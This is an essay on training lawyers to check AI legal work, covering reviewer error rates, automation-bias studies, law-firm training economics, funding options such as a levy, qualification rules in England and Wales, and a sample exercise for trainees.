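Most of the newest models have not been compared with lawyers in a published test. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the top score, 88.56%, on a large set of legal reasoning tasks as of 1 October 2026, but it has no score for lawyers. There are also early signs of AI doing legal work without supervision. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reported a win in June for an AI-powered firm with no lawyer overseeing the work before trial, though one win does not show how often such a firm makes mistakes.

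### What a checker has to be good at

A reviewer can be worse than an AI system overall and still improve its work. A solicitor who would get fifteen out of a hundred letters of advice wrong can help a system that gets five wrong, if she notices some of those five and leaves most of the correct ones alone.

Suppose the AI drafts 100 letters, 5 of them wrong, and the solicitor reviews them all. She corrects 3 of the 5 but introduces errors into 4 letters that were right. With the 2 errors she missed, 6 clients get bad advice, one more than if she hadn't reviewed the letters.

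Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer repairs more bad letters than she spoils good ones. Let *p* be the share of letters the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those that she catches and puts right, and *s* the share of good letters that she spoils. Review helps when

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *s*.

If 5% of the letters are wrong and she catches 60% of those, her review does more good than harm only if she spoils less than about 3.2% of the good ones. In the example she spoiled 4 out of 95, or 4.2%. If the AI improves until only 1% of its letters are wrong, and she still catches 60% of those, the limit drops to about 0.6%. So a reviewer can go from useful to harmful because the AI improved, even if her own skill stays the same. This is probably the strongest argument for Susskind's prediction about human checks.

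Counting errors is too crude if some matter more than others. If each mistake she caught would have made a client lose her home, and her four false corrections caused only a week's delay, the review was well worth having. She could also flag the seven letters for a colleague instead of rewriting them on her own authority. The colleague might agree about the three bad ones and leave three of the four good ones unchanged. Then only three wrong letters would go out.

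Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that anyone who relies on legal AI needs to know both how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, and that nobody has adequate evidence on either. A law firm that ran a seeded-error test would therefore have to include plenty of sound drafts, because otherwise a lawyer who objected to everything would get full marks.

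### Whether reviewers improve the AI's work

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. People with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI.

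The results of combining people and AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In a bird identification task, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This supports Lord Sales's case for expertise, but only as long as the experts outperform the AI.

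Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers up to October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone. In the minority of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. Results were better when people and AI divided the task. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples. The results also varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular kind of legal work.

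Reviewers did better in an experiment on a real court task. If someone sued for a debt does not respond, a court can give the creditor a default judgment, but it should first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Los Angeles court to build an AI assistant for this check, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. The assistant recommends a finding on each of seven requirements and quotes the passages it relied on. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and a set of real cases, and let a randomly chosen group of them use the assistant.

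The AI alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students with the assistant beat the AI alone on six of them, by one to three percentage points, but this advantage could be due to chance. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but accepted some on points that unaided students got right. False alarms remained common on the harder points. When students with the assistant rejected a case because the creditor had not proved how it came to own the debt, they were right only about one time in five.

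So people can add a little to a system that is better than they are, at least when they can compare each recommendation with a quoted passage. They needed less than an hour and a half of training. For this kind of checking, Lord Sales's expert cadre would cost far more than necessary. But a quoted passage doesn't help a reviewer notice an argument that the AI has left out. Williams thinks a reviewer can find such an omission only by redoing the work. That seems too strong, because an experienced solicitor may suspect a gap without researching the whole problem again. However, that skill takes longer than 80 minutes to learn.

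Time may limit reviewers more than skill does. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case, while the students had up to ten. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have led the court to reject them, but it had rejected none on those grounds. Vos feared this kind of approval under pressure, which in this case happened without AI.

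The clearest measurement of automation bias comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans using suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

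Experience more than doubled the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong, which gives Lord Sales's proposal some support. But the most experienced readers, who had presumably trained without AI, still got more than half of those scans wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports similar results from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

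Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. The doctors presumably ignored some of its good advice. Automation bias is also not inevitable in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not, so there was no sign that doctors were copying its assessments. The result is also consistent with the chatbot having little influence of any kind.

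### Reasons to keep a human who is less accurate

If AI becomes more accurate than the people checking it, Lord Sales could still argue that somebody has to be accountable. The futurologist Rocky Scopelliti makes this case in Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026). A regulator can discipline a lawyer, and a lawyer can explain a decision and accept responsibility for getting it wrong. But a person needs no special skill to take the blame, and a company or its insurer could pay the compensation. A lawyer who must also explain and defend the reasoning does need skill. Scopelliti warns that a signature shows who approved a document but not who did the thinking.

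A similar argument for judges rests on legitimacy. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, thinks AI should never displace what Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* calls the "fundamentally human role of judging". The right to a fair trial may also require a human judge in some cases, however accurate the machine. Anyone suitable could pronounce a machine's decision, but if people want a human being to make the decision, the judge has to be able to reach a different answer from the machine's and give reasons for it, which takes training.

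Some legal questions also depend on values that people dispute. Counsel's *AI will not kill all the lawyers* describes law as "applied morality within institutional constraint". Suppose a mother wants to move abroad with her child and the father objects. Two careful judges may disagree, and nothing that happens later will prove either right. Susskind's test of outcomes does not work well here, because people disagree about which outcome is better. Such choices require authority more than expertise, which is why juries and elected politicians can make them without legal training. But it may take a trained lawyer to notice that an AI memo presents such a choice as a technical point.

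The best reason to keep skilled human checkers, rather than have a second AI system check the first, is that AI systems can share the same mistakes. Arbel and Hoffman asked AI models a follow-up question about a contract for plastic bottles, on the price the buyer had to pay for surplus stock. A hidden clause let the supplier choose between the current market price and the cost of materials plus storage. In the 84 runs where the models had answered the main question about the contract correctly, they never got the price right, and in 81 they gave the same wrong answer, the price listed in the contract. People did far better on this question. If a firm had used these models to check each other, they would nearly always have agreed on the wrong price.

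AI markers can be too generous as well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam. It rated their use of the law and their logic far more highly than the human examiners did, even though it had the correct analysis. But GPT-4o is an old model, and Nyarko and colleagues found that an AI judge could reliably stand in for their law professors. AI checkers are therefore useful for some work, but a firm that relies on them alone may miss the mistakes they have in common.

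A reviewer has to approach a problem differently from the way the machine does to catch a shared mistake. The people who did better on the bottle question were not all lawyers, so legal training may not always be what matters. But an untrained reader would be unlikely to notice anything wrong in a more technical dispute. The need for a reviewer who is both trained and different from the machine gives Lord Sales another possible reason for protected training. A lawyer who learned contract law largely from an AI system's explanations may have picked up its mistakes, while one who learned from judgments and other lawyers would make different ones. The second lawyer's check could be valuable even if she were less accurate overall. Nobody has tested whether lawyers who train with AI come to share its errors.

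## Law firms: how many juniors, and who pays to train them

Most of the people who are meant to check AI work in the late 2030s will learn in law firms. Lord Sales expects these firms to need fewer juniors and to spend more on some of them. Official figures do not yet show the profession shrinking, but at least one large firm has warned that clients will not cover the whole cost of training.

### Solicitors, trainees and pupils

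England and Wales had 176,440 practising solicitors at the end of April 2026, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Population of solicitors in England and Wales*. That was 3.1% more than a year earlier. The number grew by 10% in the three years from April 2023, as generative AI spread, compared with 8% in the previous three years.

The Bar is growing too. The Bar Standards Board, in *Diversity at the Bar 2025* (2026), counted 19,093 barristers and pupils on 1 December 2025, 363 more than a year earlier. They included 602 pupils, the most since this series of reports began in 2015.

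These totals are a poor guide to how AI is affecting recruitment. A solicitor who qualified in April 2026 had normally started her two years of qualifying work experience by April 2024, and large firms often choose trainees about two years before they start. Some of the newest solicitors therefore got their jobs before ChatGPT existed. The total can also keep rising for years after recruitment falls, as long as more people join than leave. Trainee numbers would show a change sooner, but the regulator's monthly table doesn't include them.

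The best evidence on recruitment is a year old. In December 2025 Alex Aldridge reported, in *Barrister says that AI will 'completely destroy' the legal profession*, that graduate hiring at top law firms had fallen from its 2023–24 peak but was still well above its pre-pandemic level. His news site had found that the growth of solicitor apprenticeships for school-leavers largely explained the fall. A firm that replaces ten graduate trainees with ten apprentices hires ten fewer graduates but trains just as many future solicitors. Aldridge concluded that AI did not yet seem to be affecting recruitment at corporate firms. One reason may be that, as junior lawyers told his site, their firms struggled to fit AI into daily work and its output was often disappointing.

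AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so firms may now be making different decisions, as Vos suggested in April 2026.

### "The same quantity" of work

Lord Sales forecast that far fewer lawyers would be needed for "the same quantity" of legal work. The profession will shrink by that much only if people do not buy more legal work when it becomes cheaper.

Economists call the strength of that response the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when the price falls by 1%, people buy about 0.5% more. Suppose AI multiplies each lawyer's output by g, and competition between firms cuts the price of each piece of work to 1/g of what it was. If the elasticity is e, people will buy g^e times as much work. Each lawyer now produces g times as much, so dividing g^e by g gives the change in the number of lawyers:

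g^(e − 1)

The table starts with 100 lawyers producing 100 units of work, then doubles each lawyer's output.

| Price elasticity of demand | Units of legal work | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same quantity of work) | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

Lower prices probably increase demand much more for some kinds of legal work than for others. A family buying a house needs a solicitor to transfer the ownership only once, however cheap the service becomes. But someone with a £3,000 claim for unpaid wages may give up if a solicitor costs £2,500, and go ahead if the price drops to £1,000. AI could therefore reduce the number of property solicitors and increase the number who handle small claims.

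The formula also assumes that prices fall as fast as output rises. But Justin Curl, a Harvard law student, argues in a February 2026 essay with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper. If each lawyer's output doubled but firms cut prices by only a fifth, demand for legal work would rise by 40% at an elasticity of 1.5. The profession would then need 70 lawyers, rather than the 141 in the table.

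Lawsuits are harder to fit into the formula because one side's work creates work for the other. If a company uses AI to raise twice as many arguments, its opponent has to answer them. Both sides' lawyers could produce twice as many pages and still spend as much time on the case as before.

Some of the extra work may never reach law firms. In *AI & the Legal Profession*, slides summarising their six essays, Roberts and Wilkins report that 65% of companies' legal departments are bringing work in-house. Only 37% expect to spend more on outside lawyers, down from 58%. The figures appear to be American. Companies still need lawyers for in-house work, but they tend to hire people whom law firms have already trained. Other clients will use AI without a lawyer.

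The formula's main weakness for judging Lord Sales's proposal is that it treats all lawyers alike. If AI does the work trainees used to do, a firm could win twice as much work for its partners and still take on fewer trainees. The profession could then grow while offering beginners fewer places to learn. A smaller profession could also train its juniors well if somebody paid for the training.

### Why firms may pay too little for training

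Paul Saunders, the chief strategy and innovation officer of the Canadian law firm Stewart McKelvey, learned contract law by reading leases line by line while checking documents for clients. The clients who paid for this work were also paying for his education. A junior with an AI tool can now summarise leases in minutes instead of reading them for days, according to Slaw's *The hidden economics of the vanishing apprenticeship* (2026).

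In *Legal talent 2.0*, an article published on 4 September 2026, the international law firm Simmons & Simmons accepts that not all professional development will be "recoverable through client work". It says firms may have to treat some of it as an investment, as other companies treat research and development. It suggests that juniors could learn more by taking part in complex work while experienced lawyers explain their decisions, but acknowledges that such coaching takes up expensive time. If a partner who charges £500 an hour gives up two hours of client work a week to coach one junior, that partner's firm loses £45,000 in fees over a 45-week year.

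Simmons & Simmons did not announce a budget. Its comparison with research is flawed because a company usually owns what its researchers invent and can often stop competitors from copying it, whereas a lawyer can leave for a competitor after a few months' notice and take with her the judgement the firm helped her develop.

The economist Gary Becker observed that firms are reluctant to pay for training in what he called general skills, which are useful to many employers, because a rival can hire the trained person without having paid for the training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that law firms have traditionally got round this by charging clients for their juniors' work. The firm recovers its costs during the training, and the junior accepts lower pay at first in return for learning a valuable skill.

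AI can upset this arrangement. To use invented figures, suppose a trainee costs her firm £100,000 a year, including her pay and her supervisors' time, and clients pay £110,000 for her work. The firm makes £10,000 a year while it trains her. If AI then takes over much of that work and clients pay only £60,000 for the rest, the firm loses £40,000 a year, or £80,000 over her two years of training.

The firm could recover this money after she qualifies. If she then brings in £30,000 a year more than she costs, that will take almost three years. But a rival with no earlier loss to recover could pay her £20,000 a year more and still make £10,000 a year from her. The first firm could match that offer only by giving up most of what it hoped to recover.

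In theory the trainee could pay for her own training by accepting a lower salary, but this works only if the firm's loss on her is small. If she earns £50,000, the firm would have to cut her pay to £10,000 to avoid a loss, and £10,000 is well below the minimum wage for a full-time job.

AI may also give firms a stronger reason to train people. Garicano points out that one experienced professional could oversee far more work with AI, so each good supervisor becomes more valuable. But she also becomes more valuable to rival firms, so the firm that trained her benefits only if it can keep her.

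A lawyer who expects to become a partner and share in the profits has a reason to stay, and her firm has a reason to develop her. Julian Taylor, the senior partner of Simmons & Simmons, told Solicitors Journal's *SJ Interview* that drastic cuts to junior numbers would be dangerous because firms would lose their future partners. He also thinks firms have protected juniors too much, and that AI is an opportunity to give them more contact with clients. His argument about future partners is strongest for the juniors a firm expects to promote. It gives the firm less reason to invest in the others, some of whom will spend their careers checking AI work elsewhere.

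### Sensible decisions that add up badly

Roberts and Wilkins think the loss of training work is a failure of coordination. Each firm acts sensibly when it automates junior work, because it saves money and can hire experienced lawyers from elsewhere. If every firm does the same, there will eventually be no experienced lawyers to hire.

*The training crisis*, an essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, says that using AI well requires two skills, which people acquire at very different speeds. A lawyer can learn to work with AI in weeks or months, but needs years of legal work to develop legal judgement. A firm that neglects AI skills can therefore catch up quickly. If it stops developing legal judgement, it may not notice the shortage for a decade, and it will need about another decade to repair it.

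Lawyers seem to be aware of the problem. Legal Futures' *Lawyers worried about impact of AI on training next generation* reports a LexisNexis survey of 873 UK lawyers, in which 72% were concerned that juniors who use AI will struggle to develop legal reasoning and only 2% thought AI strengthens their learning. These opinions are gloomier than the experiments on learners justify, but they suggest that if firms fail to act, cost is a more likely reason than ignorance.

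One good objection to the idea of a training crisis is that lawyers may not need years of junior work to develop judgement. Thomson Reuters' *Designing lawyers* points out that the profession believes they do mostly because today's experts did that work. Nobody has proved that the work made them experts. If exercises can teach the same judgement in less time, firms have less training to pay for.

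Roberts and Wilkins raise the other objection themselves, in a disagreement about how well the profession can defend itself against AI. Wilkins thinks it has real defences, including the rules that give lawyers a gatekeeping role, the weight of a formal opinion letter from a law firm, and the growing number of activities that the law regulates. Roberts replies that every profession has thought it had such defences, and that AI keeps automating work people thought could not be automated. If she or Susskind is right, a firm could spend ten years developing a kind of judgement that AI can supply by then, which gives a cautious partner another reason to delay the investment.

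### A small cadre needs a larger intake

A firm that wants 100 experts in ten years' time has to start with more than 100 people, because some will move to other firms, change careers or stop work. If 10% of those remaining leave each year, about 35% will still be there after ten years, so the firm has to start with about 287. If 5% leave each year, it needs about 167, and if 20% leave, about 931.

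The 287 entrants would produce only one group of 100. For another 100 people to reach their tenth anniversary every year, the firm would need 287 new entrants every year, and would have about 1,870 lawyers at earlier stages of their careers. That would produce 100 experts a year only if everyone who stays becomes one. If only half do, the firm would need twice as many people at every stage.

Departures also raise the cost of each expert. In the earlier example, the firm lost £80,000 on each trainee who completed two years. For the group of 287, some of whom leave after the first year, the losses total nearly £22 million, or about £218,000 for each of the 100 who are still there in year ten.

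But many of those who leave a firm stay in the profession. If 10% leave the firm each year but only 4% give up legal work altogether, about 191 of the 287 would still be practising after ten years, 91 of them for other employers. This is Becker's problem, because the firm would have paid to train almost as many experts for other employers as for itself. The profession would need only about 150 entrants to have 100 experts ten years later, so the training looks much better value if firms share its cost.

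Retirement makes the timing more urgent. Of the barristers and pupils who gave their age to the Bar Standards Board, 27.4% were 55 or over in 2025, up from 16.1% in 2016. Almost all of those 55 or over learned their work before generative AI, and many will retire before anyone who starts now has ten years' experience.

Law firms have traditionally looked like a pyramid, with many juniors at the bottom whose work helps pay for the seniors. Roberts and Wilkins think firms want to become a diamond, with few juniors and a wide middle of lawyers who direct AI. They warn that firms could end up as a barbell, with juniors and senior partners but a generation missing between them.

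A diamond-shaped firm, with more lawyers in the middle than at the bottom, can work despite people leaving every year, but only if juniors move into the middle quickly. If a firm hires 20 juniors a year and loses 10% of its lawyers each year, it will have 38 lawyers in their first two years and about 105 in the next ten. The firm is a diamond if lawyers are ready to supervise AI after two years. If they need ten years, as Lord Sales's account of professional judgement suggests, most of the lawyers in the middle are still learning, and the firm has to pay them while they do.

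### Who could pay

Client fees are the simplest source of money, because they already pay for most training. A firm could stop charging for juniors' hours and recover the cost by charging more for its other work. Clients might accept this from a firm they trust with a difficult case, just as they accept that their fees help pay for its offices. But for routine work, a competitor that trains nobody could charge less. Partners could instead pay for training out of their profits. In the United States, profits at the 100 largest firms have risen by about 54% since 2019, according to Roberts and Wilkins, so the richest firms can probably afford it. A small high-street practice or a charity like the Haringey Law Centre usually has much less to spare.

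A levy would make firms that do not train juniors share the cost with those that do. Thomson Reuters describes an American proposal for a legal education fund that would take a small percentage of the revenue from legal services. England and Wales would not need a new system to collect the money, because solicitors and their firms already pay practising fees. These fees total £178 million a year, 60% of it from firms, according to Legal Futures' *SRA and Law Society to collect £224m from solicitors*.

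A levy of £100 for each practising solicitor would raise about £17.6 million. That would cover the £40,000 annual loss in the earlier example for only about 440 trainees. If the levy paid only for protected training time, it could fund a month of exercises without AI for roughly 2,100 trainees, since a month of a £100,000-a-year trainee's time costs about £8,300.

Whoever ran a levy would have to decide which training qualifies for funding. Thomson Reuters notes that the profession has no agreed definition of legal judgement, so the levy could pay for courses that teach very little of it. Firms might also claim money for training they would have provided anyway. A regulator could avoid collecting and distributing money by requiring every firm to provide the training at its own expense, but it would still have to define that training.

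Repayment terms deal with Becker's problem most directly. A trainee would agree to repay some of the cost if she left early. In the example, she might owe £80,000 on the day she qualified and nothing three years later. A rival that wanted her could pay off the debt, so the firm that trained her would get its money back. But if no rival offered to pay, she might be unable to leave a firm that treated her badly. People without family money would be most likely to turn down a job that came with such a debt.

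Many barristers already begin their careers in debt. Home students pay £13,200 to £20,200 for a Bar training course (Bar Standards Board, 2025). In the Bar Council's 2025 survey, pupils typically received an award of £30,000 to £39,999 from their chambers to live on, but the median pupil still expected to owe between £50,000 and £59,999 (*90% of pupils have positive experience*). If they had to take on another large debt, the profession would probably lose some good candidates.

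Public money could relieve both firms and trainees of the cost of training. Garicano cites Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Simmons & Simmons compares its coaching plans to the way surgeons are trained, with active teaching and gradually increasing responsibility. The comparison is good for teaching methods, but the funding differs, because UK taxpayers pay for much of a surgeon's training through the National Health Service.

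The public has an interest in lawyers who can check AI, because people can lose their homes when lawyers make mistakes, and because judges come from the same profession. But a government short of money will not want to subsidise trainees at firms whose partners earn far more than most taxpayers. It would have a better case for subsidising trainees at legal aid firms and law centres, which have little profit to spend on training and serve people who cannot afford a lawyer.

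A levy that funds a few weeks of protected training a year looks like the most practical of these methods for solicitors in general. It spreads the cost across the firms that benefit, and it is small enough to test. Large firms could pay for longer training themselves, since they have the most to gain from keeping the lawyers they train.

### Who gets chosen

Somebody would have to select Lord Sales's smaller cadre. The earlier firms choose, the less they know about how a person will perform as a lawyer, and the more they have to rely on things like her university and exam results. Students' chances of getting pupillage are already related to the class of their first degree, according to the Bar Standards Board's 2025 statistics. A good degree may well predict legal ability, but it also reflects the education somebody had before the age of 21.

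About one in three barristers who told the board what kind of school they went to had attended a fee-paying school in the UK, compared with about 6.5% of schoolchildren in England who attend one now. More than a third of the Bar did not answer, so the true share is uncertain, but it would be 19.3% even if none of them had gone to such a school. If firms select the cadre by similar methods, the lawyers who supervise AI could come from a narrow group. They might then share some blind spots, which would make them less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

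Early decisions can miss good people too. In the Bar Council's survey, 39% of pupils won pupillage in their first round of applications, but 14% needed four or more. If the profession had allowed only one attempt, that 14% would not have become barristers.

Apprenticeships are another way into the profession, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority has found evidence that they help people from less privileged backgrounds become solicitors, according to Legal Futures' *"Clear evidence" that solicitor apprenticeships aid social mobility*. But an apprentice who starts at 18 learns more of her law at work than a graduate does, so she would lose more of her training if AI took over the junior work. A firm that gave protected training only to its graduate recruits would add to her disadvantage.

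Firms can reduce these risks by giving every recruit some protected training and waiting several years to choose whom to invest in more heavily. By then they would have seen how each recruit handles real cases, and could use seeded-error tests to compare how well recruits check AI work. Firms have to start with far more people than they need anyway, because so many will leave. Waiting costs more, since the firm trains people it will not choose, but some of those people will also check AI work, wherever they end up working.

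Later selection can also exclude people because more of them are caring for children by then. Among people at the Bar who answered the board's question, about 41% of women and 23% of men are the main carer for a child. The share is about 8% among pupils and nearly a third among barristers who have finished pupillage but are not King's Counsel, the Bar's senior rank. If a firm offers its most intensive training as full-time work with long hours during the years when many lawyers have young children, it will lose some of the people it has just spent years preparing. It could let them spread the training over a longer period, or start it when their children are older.

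## Qualification rules and a test of training without AI

Neither the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) nor the Bar Standards Board requires training without AI, but neither forbids it, so a law firm can offer it without a regulator's permission. Solicitors already take their main exam without AI. The rules are weakest on work experience, because nobody has to check how well a future solicitor did the work or how much of it she did herself.

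### How solicitors and barristers qualify

The SRA admits people as solicitors if they have a degree or its equivalent, pass the SQE, complete two years of qualifying work experience, are of suitable character and are proficient in English or Welsh. The degree need not be in law, and each university sets its own rules on AI.

The SQE has two parts. SQE1 consists of two multiple-choice papers on legal knowledge, and Rose (2026), in *Less pressure, more resits*, puts its pass rate at around 50%. SQE2 tests practical skills such as interviewing, advocacy and legal research in realistic scenarios, according to the SRA's 2025 evaluation of the exam, *Solicitors Qualifying Examination*. The SRA's *Statement of Solicitor Competence mapped against SQE1 Functioning Legal Knowledge* shows that SQE1 covers only seven of the 18 competences expected of solicitors, leaving much of the assessment to SQE2.

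Candidates sit both parts of the SQE under exam conditions, so a student who has relied on AI throughout her degree has good reason to practise without it first. The SRA now wants to abolish the limit of three attempts at each component, which it considers unnecessary for maintaining standards.

Future barristers take a law degree or a conversion course, then a Bar training course, then pupillage, which usually lasts a year. Nearly six in ten Bar students from the UK do not secure a pupillage within five years of starting the course, according to Legal Futures' *Six out of 10 British Bar students do not secure a pupillage* (2026). Training without AI on the Bar course would therefore reach many people who never practise as barristers. During pupillage, it would reach only about 600 people at a time, nearly all of them about to start advising clients.

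| Stage | Use of AI | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|
| University degree | Each university decides | The university |
| SQE1 and SQE2 | Excluded by exam conditions | The SRA's exam provider |
| Qualifying work experience | Not mentioned in the rules | Nobody has to |
| Pupillage | Allowed, within a barrister's existing duties | Supervisors in chambers |
| After qualification | Allowed, within existing duties | Mostly the lawyer and her employer |

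### Who checks work experience

A future solicitor can gain her two years of experience at up to four organisations, including law clinics and companies' legal departments. She must help to provide real legal services and have the chance to develop at least two of the SRA's competences, according to the SRA's *Employers and qualifying work experience*.

A solicitor or a firm's compliance officer then confirms how long she worked, that she had this chance, and whether anything happened that casts doubt on her character. The person confirming need not have supervised her, and can look at her training diary or talk to whoever did. The SRA reminds them in *Solicitors and Compliance Officers for Legal Practice (COLPs) confirming qualifying work experience* that they are "not confirming whether a candidate is competent to practise", because the SQE will assess that.

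The SRA made the same choice when it designed the system. It said that an outside solicitor who confirms somebody's experience need not check the quality of the work, because SQE2 would do so (Legal Futures' *SRA bids to reassure critics of solicitor-free workplace training under SQE regime*). But candidates may take SQE2 before they start their work experience. A candidate could pass it, spend the next two years handing AI drafts to a supervisor, and qualify without anyone testing what she had learned in that time.

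The SRA expects more from the firms it regulates. In *Meeting our standards for good qualifying work experience* (2020, updated 2025), it asks them to offer varied work, regular feedback and a supervisor who makes sure the work is good. It warns that repetitive administrative tasks are unlikely to develop the skills SQE2 tests. However, experience that falls short of this standard still counts towards qualification, and a solicitor who refuses to confirm it may be breaking the SRA's rules. The guidance does not mention AI.

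A survey for the SRA's evaluation covered candidates who took the exam in 2023 and 2024. Of those who had completed their work experience, 78% were satisfied with their supervision and 73% agreed that it had helped them feel ready to practise. These are candidates' own opinions, and trainees who rely on AI, like the Turkish pupils, may not notice that they are learning less.

The SRA could partly close this gap by adding a question to the confirmation form about whether the trainee had regularly done legal work without AI and received detailed criticism of it. The answer would not prove that she was competent, but the question would make someone responsible for checking.

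### Rules on supervising AI

The SRA's statement of solicitor competence already requires solicitors to recognise gaps in information and evaluate its reliability, as Legal Futures points out in *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026). In a consultation from 8 October to 3 December 2026, the SRA proposed that the statement mention AI explicitly. Solicitors doing legal research would have to check AI output against primary sources, such as judgments and legislation. A new section on supervision would cover oversight of technology, Legal Futures reports.

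The SRA expects to publish the final version of the statement in April 2027. The SQE tests candidates against this statement, so the exam may eventually test how well they check AI output. It does not do so now, and Alan Ma of Birmingham City University complains that it does not test candidates on risks such as fabricated authorities (New Law Journal's *AI skills gap exposed in solicitor exams*).

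Comparing the work with primary sources would not reveal a missing argument, such as the one about the café owner's final deadline. The existing duty to recognise gaps covers that kind of error, but it is of limited use if nobody checks whether people can perform it.

Barristers are in a similar position. The Bar Standards Board (2026) introduced guidance on 18 May, partly in response to *Ayinde*. The guidance explains how barristers' existing duties apply to AI and advises them to maintain a basic level of technological knowledge. Spencer West's *The BSB’s new AI guidance* (2026) interprets this as a duty of competence even for barristers who never use AI.

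The SRA also consulted in 2026 on stricter rules for how solicitors keep their skills up to date after qualifying. It had found that many concentrate on technical legal knowledge and neglect the wider skills they need (Legal Futures' *SRA unveils plan for beefed-up continuing competence regime*).

The SRA does not audit everything firms do, and Eleonora Dimitrova expects it to examine their use of AI mostly after complaints, disputes or other signs of trouble. In Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), she argues that it will focus more on why a firm chose a system and what risks it identified than on whether anyone checked a particular answer. If she is right, a firm with excellent records could satisfy the SRA even if its reviewers miss many mistakes.

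One study suggests that tests of knowledge would not identify those reviewers. The accountancy firm KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin gave 523 of KPMG's early-career staff in the United States an AI agent and tasks modelled on client work. About half did better than the AI alone, but 24% did worse, Legal Futures reports. Those who did worse scored as well as the best group on measures such as critical thinking and subject knowledge. They challenged the AI, but often on irrelevant points or in ways that misdirected it.

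None of them were lawyers, and all were near the start of their careers, so the study does not refute Lord Sales's claim that checking draws on skills people acquire by doing the work. But it is a good reason to test people's checking directly.

### One exercise, step by step

Suppose a hotel owed a joiner £20,000 for a staircase, due by 1 March 2020, and never paid in full. In December 2026 he asks whether he can still sue. He normally has six years to claim an unpaid bill, which would make him nine months late. But if the hotel paid part of the bill during those six years, the period restarts from the date of that payment.

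A firm could turn this into an exercise for a trainee. She gets about 30 pages of invoices, emails and bank statements, and has four hours to write a two-page note. She can use a legal database with its AI features switched off. She also lists the sources she rejected, with a reason for each. She finds the six-year rule and concludes that the joiner is too late.

A senior lawyer reads the note and spends 45 minutes discussing it with her. He asks whether anything could restart the six years, without telling her the answer. She returns to the legislation and finds the rule about part payments. Then she finds that the hotel paid £500 in June 2022. The payment's reference number belongs to a different invoice, for mending a door, so it does not count as part payment for the staircase. Her conclusion was right, but she had reached it without checking for a part payment, the one fact that could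 have changed it. She spends an hour rewriting the note.

She gives the same papers to an AI system only at this point. Its memo explains the part-payment rule better than hers, but it treats the £500 as payment towards the staircase and gives June 2028 as the joiner's deadline to sue.

Finally, she writes a page on the differences between the two versions and how she decided which was right. She might record that the AI produced the part-payment rule immediately, while she needed a hint, but that it did not match the payment to an invoice. She might also note that next time she should look for exceptions to a time limit before relying on it. The senior lawyer reads this page too, because its lesson may be wrong.

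Often the AI's memo will be right about everything, and her page will list what she missed, which is still useful to her. If this happens every month to every trainee, the firm has also learned that its juniors add little by checking this kind of work, as Susskind would predict.

Having trainees try the problem before they see the AI's answer is sensible, but the Berlin experiment found no clear benefit from working alone first.

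### How many hours, which tasks and when

The exercise takes the trainee one working day (about seven and a half hours) and the senior lawyer about an hour and a half. A trainee who did one a month for two years would spend 24 days on them, around 5% of her working time, and the senior lawyer would spend 36 hours. This is far less than the thousands of hours of junior work that earlier generations did, and no experiment shows whether it would be enough.

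The firm could spread the 24 exercises evenly over the 24 months. Alternatively, it could hold 12 in the first three months, before trainees use AI for clients, and the other 12 over the remaining 21 months. The second plan looks better, because the patent lawyers' results support starting without AI and the Boeing 747 pilots' results support continued practice.

According to the SRA's *Employers and qualifying work experience*, only real legal services, not simulated ones, count as qualifying work experience. A trainee therefore could not qualify by doing only exercises on closed files. One day a month of such exercises within an ordinary job is unlikely to cause difficulty, and a firm that wanted to be safe could sometimes use a live client's question instead.

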